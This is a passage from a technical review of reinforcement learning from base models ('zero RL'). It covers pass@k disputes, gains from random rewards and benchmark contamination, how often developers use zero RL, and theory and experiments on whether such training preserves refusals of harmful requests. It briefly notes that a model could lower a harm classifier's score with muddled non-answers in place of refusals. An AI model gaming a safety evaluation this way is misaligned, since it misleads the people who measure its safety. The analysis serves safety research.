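These findings feed a dispute about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve the same ones more reliably. Both sides measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

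$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128 is about 92%. RL then raises the first problem to 80% and lowers the second to 0%. Pass@1 rises to 40%, which makes the model much more useful, but pass@128 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. The RL-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base models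 could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could.

Guessing does not seem to explain the result, although the samples checked were small. A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models had solved. For the base model, 24 of 25 problems had at least one correct line of reasoning. On AIME the figure was 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case.

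In a check of only two AIME problems, the team also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself. A distilled model outperformed its base model at every k, so learning from a stronger model's reasoning did widen the range of problems it could solve.

Zeng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from experiments with Mistral-Small-24B. On the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 math competitions, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model up to k = 128. They argue that RL must have improved the model's reasoning, because a base model that already had the ability should have caught up as k increased.

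The two results come from different models, so they do not directly contradict each other. Yue and colleagues tested the Llama and Qwen models released with *SimpleRL-Zoo*, but not Mistral-Small-24B. Mistral also began with almost no verification or backtracking, while the larger Qwen models began with plenty, so Mistral may have had more to gain. A result "up to k = 128" also does not show what happens at 1,000 attempts.

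The mathematics experiments in Yue and colleagues' paper used zero RL, but the coding experiments did not. One coding model, CodeR1-Zero, started from an instruct model despite its name, and the other started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The coding results are therefore evidence about RLVR in general.

Later work suggests both effects are real. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, RL alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When SFT on the same questions came first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers attribute this to the model having less left to discover once it has seen the solutions. Ettinger and colleagues also report a rise in pass@32 for Olmo 3 RL-Zero.

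This could help explain the Qwen results. If Qwen's pretraining included many worked solutions, zero RL on a Qwen base model would resemble SFT followed by RL. This is a conjecture, and it isn't clear that it applies to Llama. The newer results also stop at 32 attempts, and some of the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests had not yet caught up by that point.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) say in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that RL works when the base model already gives the wanted behaviour a high enough probability. How high depends on the training set-up. *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s results with easy and hard problems suggest that a developer could start with problems the model can sometimes solve and then move to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training in this order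 can take a model beyond what its base model could do.

Zero RL probably works mainly by making rare successes common, which can sometimes build up to solutions the base model would almost never have found. Whether RL amplifies existing behaviours or creates new ones matters less for safety than for the theory of reasoning, because a behaviour that appears once in 500 answers is easy to miss when testing the base model, and RL may make it the model's usual response.

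### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some evidence that RL draws out existing abilities comes from training with rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
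|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| The same, but only on problems where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random gave Qwen almost three-quarters of the gain it got from correct rewards. Random rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo 2 models, whose performance stayed flat or got worse. Many papers had presented new kinds of reward that seemed to work, but had tested them mainly on Qwen, so their gains may have had little to do with the reward.

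Shao and colleagues offer one of several competing explanations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were random.

In a later revision, the team attributed random rewards' tendency to favour some habits to GRPO's clipping. Random rewards raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel out. Clipping upsets this balance because, once a token's probability has changed too much, it blocks any update that would move the probability further away.

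Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token starts at a probability of 0.5. If its probability rises above 0.6, only updates that lower it count, and if it falls below 0.4, only updates that raise it count. A token that starts at 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1. Clipping can therefore block updates that lower this token's probability but never those that raise it. Over many updates, the model's most likely behaviors become even more likely.

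Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a version of this calculation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and think that the habit being strengthened is recall from memory. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both scored 0% on a benchmark released after the Qwen model. Qwen's pretraining data evidently contained many of the MATH-500 problems, probably with solutions, which is known as contamination.

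The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. This is good evidence that contamination inflates the MATH-500 results, and also evidence that RL with correct rewards does more than retrieve memorised answers.

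Part of the gain also comes from the template. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's chat template and 69.0% with the question alone. Training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%. Removing the template therefore gives most of that improvement without any training.

Contamination cannot be the whole explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can help on uncontaminated problems too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) tested this with newly generated word problems and checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B.

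At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. A checkpoint from 5 billion tokens into midtraining solved 13.5%, and random rewards raised that by 26.8 points on average. That gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%.

Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Random rewards can bring out an ability on some checkpoints without any memorised answers, but they are no substitute for correct rewards.

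Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When random tokens replaced the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction alone seems to have made the model behave as if it were solving problems, and chance rewards sometimes strengthened that behaviour.

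This complicates a check by the Olmo 3 team, who trained their base model with random rewards, saw no improvement on any benchmark, and took this as evidence that the test problems had not leaked into pretraining. Mao and colleagues got large gains from random rewards on a checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B from late in midtraining. They used easier, newly generated problems, so the two findings can both be right. Still, a gain from random rewards doesn't prove contamination, and the lack of one is only modest evidence against it.

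*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The important result for safety is that training made Qwen use code far more often, although none of the rewards were designed to encourage this. RL can evidently strengthen a habit from pretraining even when the reward isn't based on it.

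### How much assistant text a base model has already seen

A model trained without SFT may still have seen examples of an assistant answering questions, because pretraining data can contain them by accident or by design.

The supplement to the *Nature* paper on R1 says that some web pages in DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek did not add them deliberately. Even so, of the base models that Liu and colleagues tested without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a question instead of continuing the text. They describe it as nearly a pure base model.

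Qwen2.5 is further from that ideal. Its developers pretrained it on a lot of synthetic data (text written by other models), which Zeng and colleagues credit for its ability to follow instructions and reflect on its work. The developers also trained the specialised Qwen2.5-Math models on question-and-answer pairs from a chat model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answered every question in their test without a template, and they describe these models as already resembling ones that have had SFT.

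The Olmo models are deliberately trained on instruction data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of it, from a dataset called FLAN, in the collection used for OLMo 2's midtraining. The 1-billion-parameter model in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* was trained on the same collection. The instruction data may help explain why random rewards began to work on OLMo 2 soon after midtraining started, though Mao and colleagues did not test which data was responsible.

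Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. The instruction data includes Tülu 3's SFT set. About 12% of the original set teaches models when not to comply, so if the team kept those examples, the Olmo 3 base model was trained directly on refusals.

That would help explain why this base model refused 56.3% of unsafe requests in Wang and colleagues' test. But instruction data doesn't necessarily teach a model to refuse. FLAN consists mostly of ordinary language tasks phrased as instructions, which teach a model to answer but give it little practice in refusing.

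A zero model can therefore inherit an assistant's habits, including refusals, from a base model that no one has formally post-trained. DeepSeek's conversation template makes those habits more likely to appear. A zero model's refusal of a harmful request is not evidence that learning to reason made it safer. If the model complies, RL may have weakened a habit of refusing, or the base model may never have had one.

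To tell these apart, researchers need to give the base model and the zero model the same requests in the same template. They also need to test more than one family of base models. A zero model built on Olmo 3 may refuse because of its midtraining data, and one built on a base model trained on less assistant text could behave quite differently after the same RL.

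## How often models are trained this way

Zero RL is common in research papers and rare in commercial products. Nobody seems to have published a count of models trained with RL directly from a base checkpoint, so both claims rest on indirect evidence. That evidence differs between experiments in papers, models that anyone can download, and commercial models.

### Experiments in papers

Ettinger and colleagues write that RLVR from a base model has become "the standard large-scale benchmark for RL algorithms". They are referring to papers that propose a better training algorithm. If every team starts from the same base model, a higher score is more likely to come from the algorithm than from someone else's post-training.

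DeepSeek's zero run on Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 47% on AIME 2024, became a target for other researchers. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, changed how GRPO clips updates and samples questions, and reached 50% from the same base model. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also beat DeepSeek's run from that base, using the older PPO algorithm and no KL penalty.

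Ettinger and colleagues support their statement with three example papers, so it is a judgement by specialists about what is normal in their field. Researchers have continued the practice since. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares six ways of choosing training problems on four sizes of Qwen2.5 base model and one Llama base model. It uses 12 random seeds for the main model and three for each of the others, which makes 144 training runs if the team trained every combination separately. Counting papers is therefore a poor way to estimate how many models researchers train.

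*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a catalogue. It records the training history of 120 model versions to find out where reasoning models pick up the habit of writing "wait". The 120 include 18 zero runs from base models that rarely or never used the word. The team chose models that suited their question, so 18 out of 120 is not an estimate of how common zero RL is.

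But the 18 runs started from only nine base models, all from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Zeng and colleagues had already complained in 2025 that most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen2.5, so much of what researchers know about zero models may apply only to Qwen models.

Most of these models are also small, which *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the cost of computing. The main exception is the paper's own work, in which a team from Renmin University of China, two other universities and Ant Group applied zero RL to base models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters, using 320 Nvidia H200 chips.

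Many RLVR papers don't use zero RL. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), for example, lists five models, all of them instruct models. Counting every RLVR paper as a zero RL paper would therefore overstate how common zero RL is.

Researchers often use "base" for whatever model their own training started from, so searching for the word doesn't solve the problem. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) call Qwen3-4B and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 their base models, though they state that both had already gone through a cold start. *Witness Overlap* (2026) lists Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as "base".

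Checkpoint names are more reliable but can still mislead. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) uses Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, which are true base models, but fine-tunes both on worked reasoning for about 3,000 steps before starting RL. Relying on names can also miss cases of zero RL, because some base models, such as Qwen2.5-32B, don't have "base" in their names. An accurate count would require reading the training section of each paper.

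### Models anyone can download

Several groups have released the weights of their zero models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The table lists the best-known ones. Each download figure covers one month, but the months differ, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale.

| Zero model | Developer | Parameters | Base model | Announced | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
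| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek | 671B | DeepSeek-V3-Base | January 2025 | 5,030 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Hu and colleagues | 0.5B to 32B | Qwen2.5 | March 2025 | 471 for the 7B version |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua | 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | March 2025 | 2,161 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Zeng and colleagues | 0.5B to 32B | Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5 | 2025 | not available |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Xiaomi | 7B | MiMo-7B-Base | April 2025 | 1,080 |
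| Olmo 3 RL-Zero, five versions | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | 7B | Olmo 3 7B | November 2025 | not available |
| Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero, mathematics and code | Ai2 | 7B | Olmo 3 7B | December 2025 | 1,763 for mathematics |

The list isn't complete. Kou and colleagues also tested the released zero models Oat-Zero and General-Reasoner, the latter built on Qwen3 base models. QwenPilot's *FIPO*, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2026, probably belongs on the list too. Its model card lists Qwen2.5-32B as the base and DAPO's mathematics problems as the training data, but those facts alone don't rule out a cold start.

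Developers mostly present these models as research material. On its *Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math* page, Ai2 calls the family "experimental" and says it is meant for the scientific study of RLVR. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) describes the code version similarly.

People download models trained with reinforcement learning directly on a base model far less than the finished models released alongside them. On Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-R1* page, in a snapshot from 2025, R1 had 1.21 million downloads in a month, about 240 times as many as R1-Zero. The ten models on that page had about 10.1 million downloads in total, and R1-Zero accounted for one in 2,000 of them. R1 and R1-Zero are the same size, so size can't explain the gap.

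Xiaomi's *MiMo* page shows the same pattern. MiMo-7B-RL, which had a cold start before RL, had 99,100 downloads, while the zero model had 1,080 and the version that had gone through SFT but not yet RL had 1,300. People seem to treat the zero model much like an intermediate checkpoint, as something to study rather than use.

These numbers are crude, because one download might serve a single experiment or a hosting company with thousands of users. They also vary widely between snapshots. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 7B model had 3,159 monthly downloads in one and 471 in another. The counts also exclude copies, such as DevQuasar's *deepseek-ai.DeepSeek-R1-Zero-GGUF*, one of at least four compressed versions of R1-Zero, which had 1,356 monthly downloads. Still, errors of this size could hardly account for a 240-fold difference.

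Counting the models derived from a base model works even less well. Hugging Face listed 105 fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B in one snapshot, but that count doesn't separate models trained with zero RL from those trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The site's "base model" field is also ambiguous, as the term is in papers, because it can list a model that has already been fine-tuned. For Skywork's reasoning model OR1-32B-Preview, the field lists a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

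Even careful developers make mistakes in these records. Ai2's page for its mathematics model lists the mathematics dataset in one place and the code dataset in another. Users can also keep incomplete records. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested several SimpleRL models in an early run but, for one base model, did not record which of three releases it had used.

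Counting released weights also misses most of the training runs. A researcher who runs 144 experiments has little reason to upload all 144 models, and a company that tries zero RL internally may upload none. Download counts for base models don't show how many people went on to train them with RL.

### Models offered as products

The best evidence about products is the technical reports that developers publish with their open-weight models. Most of the reports examined here describe SFT before RL. DeepSeek added a cold start when it turned R1-Zero's method into R1, and it has used SFT before RL ever since. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, by applying SFT and then RL with GRPO to the base model. DeepSeek then distills the experts into one model, which generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities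 the experts assign to them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls SFT followed by RL and this kind of distillation "the standard paradigm".

Other developers also use SFT before RL. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes SFT on many kinds of task, then RL for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT as teaching the basic reasoning skills that RL later combines. Kou and colleagues list three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models as having had SFT and RL. Olmo 3 Think had SFT and preference training before RL. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), calls SFT plus RL the dominant recipe for today's reasoning models.

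The most interesting exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of six open models. The developers trained the models with 375, 7 and 3.7 billion parameters with RL and then SFT. Two others had no RL stage and went straight from midtraining to SFT. This suggests that RL in the first three also began right after midtraining, which would make it zero RL. If so, a developer has used zero RL in a large production model, but followed it with SFT before release.

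The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, had no SFT. It would count as a zero model if its post-training consisted only of RLVR.

This evidence doesn't cover the strongest models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish their training recipes in this detail. The DAPO paper complained in 2025 that such details were missing for OpenAI's o1 and even from the R1 report. Developers of closed models may well use the same order of training as developers of open ones, since they face the same problems, but outsiders can't check.

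Zero RL can also contribute to a product without producing the model that customers use, for example as a test during development. Nathan Lambert (2025), one of Olmo 3's developers, writes in *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that the team relied on RL runs from base models for feedback throughout development, including when choosing midtraining data. Companies could be doing such runs often without leaving a public trace.

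Zero models are also used to generate training text for other models, so a customer who never uses a zero model may still use a model trained on its output. DeepSeek edited R1-Zero's answers and used them as cold-start data for R1. The Solar Open developers included successful answers from preliminary RL runs in their SFT set, although those runs may not have started from a base model.

A few zero models are available commercially. The hosting company Featherless lists MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, so a customer could build an application on it. Such availability is a much weaker form of use than a developer choosing a zero model as its main product. ARC Prize also had difficulty finding a host for R1-Zero, which suggests that demand was low.

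Loose descriptions of training probably make zero RL look more common in products than it is. In his post on Olmo 3, Lambert credits R1 with showing developers how to start post-training with RL on the base model, and dismisses the cold start as "an implementation detail". That shorthand is reasonable when discussing reasoning scores, but the cold start matters more for safety because it can include examples of refusals.

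### Why developers usually fine-tune first

Xiaomi's *MiMo-7B-RL-Zero* page allows an unusually direct comparison, because the company released four versions of the same model. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Base model | Zero RL | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 32.9 | 56.4 | 58.7 | 68.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.3 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 55.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.9 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
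| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 49.3 |

Zero RL alone and SFT alone gave similar results, and doing both was better on every test. This is a strong argument for a cold start if a company wants the highest score.

Xiaomi's result seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that SFT lowered Mistral's final score. But Zeng and colleagues used short worked solutions as SFT examples, while Kou and colleagues class MiMo's SFT model among those fine-tuned on reasoning traces, which show the full process of reaching an answer. The choice of examples probably matters more than whether there is an SFT stage. Xiaomi doesn't present the two routes as a controlled experiment, though, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

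An SFT cold start can also help RL by making correct answers more likely, since GRPO needs at least an occasional one. If a model solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 answers has only about a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. If a cold start raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%.

*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) gives this as the reason for its cold start. The model learns to turn practical planning problems, such as scheduling, into mathematical ones. Before GRPO, its developers fine-tuned the base model on 1,410 checked examples, including 405 from a group of problems that the base model had never solved. This SFT stage took just 25 updates, so a cold start can be very small compared with the RL that follows.

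Another common argument for a cold start is stability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style overview, states that without one, RL on a base model is unstable and produces mixed languages and repetitive loops. This is too strong as a general rule. R1-Zero did mix languages, but it trained for 10,400 updates and kept improving.

The Ring-Zero experiments suggest that keeping training stable is an engineering problem. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities, even with identical weights. In one test on the 104-billion-parameter model, these differences built up and training collapsed within about 800 steps. Using the training software's own probabilities in the update kept it stable. Removing the KL penalty also made training crash, although Hu and colleagues had trained a smaller model without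 one. A company can solve these problems, but a short round of SFT may take less work than finding out which ones it has.

Despite the name of their model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, even Tang and colleagues used zero RL in the strict sense only in the first stage of training. After that stage, the model's answers were very long and often repetitive. The team collected its shortest correct answers, had the model cut redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result before continuing with RL. This fine-tuning is a cold start, even though the data came from the model itself.

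The trillion-parameter model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 after the first stage (zero RL), 88.1% after fine-tuning and 92.5% after more RL. The eight leading models in the team's comparison scored between 89.8% and 98.3%. Zero RL alone brought the model fairly close to that range, but the later stages made it competitive.

Products also have to do more than solve problems with checkable answers. SFT teaches a model to follow instructions and use the chat format, as the Solar Open developers point out. It can also raise reasoning scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026) compares an SFT checkpoint that had not yet had RL with the public release of GLM-4.5-Air, which had. The checkpoint scored 24.2 points higher on one test of instruction following and 6.6 and 3.5 points higher on two years of AIME, but 5.7 points lower on graduate-level science.

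For small models, the usual alternative is distillation. Lambert writes that distillation followed by preference training and RLVR is becoming an accessible and highly capable approach for models of up to 32 billion parameters. This fits DeepSeek's comparison, in which distillation easily beat zero RL on Qwen2.5-32B.

Zero RL makes more sense for developers of the largest models, who may have no stronger model to copy. It needs no worked reasoning from people or other models, and it seems to work better on larger models. After the first RL stage, Tang and colleagues' 104-billion-parameter model scored 71.2% on AIME 2024, while their trillion-parameter model scored 89.1%.

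A large zero model could also be worth the cost of training if it is used as a teacher for other models. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 examples of their model's reasoning, it scored 78.4%, compared with 72.6% for the version DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. The two teachers differ in size and age as well as in training method, so the higher score may not be due to zero RL. But if developers do adopt zero RL more widely, they may well use it to train models that generate SFT data for other models.

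## What theory says about behaviour that the reward does not measure

An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the model was polite or rude while reaching it. Theory predicts fairly exactly what happens to such differences on the training questions, but it predicts much less about prompts outside the training set, such as a request for help with a massacre.

### The best possible result of training

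Take a single question $x$ and ignore the details of GRPO, such as clipping and the rescaling of rewards within a group. RL with a KL penalty then looks for the answer probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward and KL measures how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The solution is

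$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that for any candidate $q$ the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The KL term is zero when $q = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so nothing beats $\pi^*$.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. In zero RL, the prior is the base model.

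Suppose 20% of a base model's answers to a question are correct, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the weight of each correct answer by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and leaves the weight of each wrong answer unchanged. The table also divides the answers by tone, which the reward ignores.

| Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 15% | 48.7% |
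| Correct and rude | 5% | 16.2% |
| Wrong and polite | 40% | 17.6% |
| Wrong and rude | 40% | 17.6% |

Correct answers rise from 20% to about 65%, and three out of four of them are still polite. The ratio of motives behind correct answers would also stay the same if some came from reasoning about how to help the user and others from reasoning about how to score well.

The overall share of rude answers does fall, from 45% to 34%, because rudeness was more common among the wrong answers. An outcome reward can therefore change behaviour it doesn't measure if that behaviour is correlated with success or failure.

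The formula applies to one question at a time, and a zero run on mathematics calculates no reward or KL penalty for the massacre request. If a model could adjust its response to each prompt separately, its response to that request would not change. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its algebra may also change how it handles the request. Outcome reward does not directly add or remove values, and any change on other prompts comes through generalisation, which the formula does not describe.

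### Whether real training keeps the mix

In practice, a model learns from a few sampled answers at a time, so chance can lead it to favour some answers over others that earn the same reward. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this with a toy model that chose among 300 responses. Two groups of 20 responses were correct, equally likely at the start and equally rewarded. Their probabilities still diverged, generally by more when the model sampled fewer responses per step.

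The team then made 900 runs with a KL penalty, some with groups of unequal size. In 92% of the runs, one group became so rare that the model sampled it less than once per step on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 steps. So if polite and rude answers are both correct, one style may disappear by chance.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that RLVR updates push probability towards the most likely next token, whether the sampled answer was right or wrong. If so, RLVR would strengthen behaviour that is already common in the base model, much as random rewards made Qwen use code more often.

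Researchers disagree about how much the KL penalty affects the variety of answers a model gives. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that without the penalty, every mix of correct answers earns the same reward, so the training process alone determines which mix results. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising expected reward itself, and says the penalty only counteracts that effect.

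Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) are more optimistic. In *RL's Razor*, they proved that under idealised conditions, RL without a penalty still ends at the successful model closest to the starting one. If the model can represent any set of probabilities, the result is the same as sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers, so the three-to-one mix of tones would remain.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no KL penalty. RL left the model's scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT on the same prompts lowered them. Further comparisons suggested that RL causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion and found that the KL penalty did not explain the difference.

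These results are only indirect evidence about zero models, because the experiments started from an instruct model and tested skills such as coding and general knowledge, not refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a model forgets more the further it moves from its starting point on the new task. According to DeepSeek's supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, thousands of RL steps can take a model far from its initial reference model. A long zero run could therefore cause more forgetting than these short ones, which would fit R1-Zero's lower score on following instructions.

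### The argument that RLVR preserves safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, used the same formula to argue that RLVR can improve reasoning without weakening a model's safety guardrails. They divide responses into "paths" and assume that each path has a fixed chance $g$ of being correct and a fixed chance $s$ of being safe. If training reaches the optimum, average safety changes by at most

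$$\frac{\left|\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(s,\, e^{g/\beta}\right)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{g/\beta}\right]}.$$

The covariance measures whether safe paths also tend to be successful. In the earlier example, where politeness stands in for safety, the expression equals 0.11, matching the rise in polite answers from 55% to 66%. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. The team argue that a well-designed reward can achieve this by being zero outside the target task.

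If no response to the massacre request earns a reward, safety and success are automatically independent on that prompt, and the theorem predicts no change. But this prediction holds only for an ideal model that adjusts each response separately. Assuming such a model leaves out generalisation, which is the hardest part of the problem and how training on mathematics would do any damage.

The paper also gives a worst-case bound on the change in safety when independence fails, $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$, which uses another measure of the distance between the two models. In the earlier example this bound is 1.12, and it approaches 2 as β shrinks. Safety runs from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 doesn't rule out any possible change.

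The experiments are more informative. Before and after training, Cho and colleagues gave models 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections and used a classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful. The table combines the results from the five collections, weighted by size.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Zero RL, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
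| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | Zero RL with GRPO, mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | Zero RL with REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

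The paper lists the REINFORCE++ model under the mathematics base model in one table and under the 7B instruct model in another. The mathematics base model is the more likely starting point, because it fits both the average change the paper reports and the trained model's mathematics scores.

On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful replies by about 3 points, while SFT raised it by about 25. But the whole RLVR improvement came from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the other four runs, the rate rose by an average of 2.4 points. The clearest increase was in the 32B instruct model, whose rate on the largest collection rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which sampling error would not easily explain.

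RLVR did much less damage than SFT in these tests, but the comparison is uneven because the two SFT models learned far more. Their accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%, while the 32B model trained with RLVR reached only 16.7%. A model whose reasoning changes less may also change less in safety.

The large drops for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are also hard to interpret. The classifier does not count vague or very short replies as harmful, so a model could improve its score by answering a harmful request with muddled mathematics instead of refusing it.

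### How far the argument applies to zero RL

A base model may have few guardrails for RL to preserve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful replies to 60% of the prompts before any RL, about four times the rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If RL had left this behaviour unchanged, the rate would have stayed at 60%, and it was still 39% after the better of the model's two zero runs.

The KL penalty also constrains the model only weakly. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B one, so the penalty can hardly explain why their models changed so little. DeepSeek used the same settings for its zero run on Qwen2.5-32B as for R1-Zero, with β at 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps. According to the supplement, replacing the reference model balances stability against room to explore.

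Each replacement makes the latest model the new prior in the formula. If training reached the optimum every time, correct answers in the earlier example would rise from 20% to 65%, then 93%, then 99%, and the mix of tones among them would stay at three to one. In real training, though, chance might shift the mix to five to one, and after the next replacement the penalty would keep the model near that new mix. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps allowed about 25 such replacements.

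Other developers drop the penalty altogether, as Hu and colleagues did for Open-Reasoner-Zero. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right that a model stays close to its starting point because it learns from its own answers, dropping the penalty may matter little in a short run. Over a long run, however, nothing pulls the model back towards its base.

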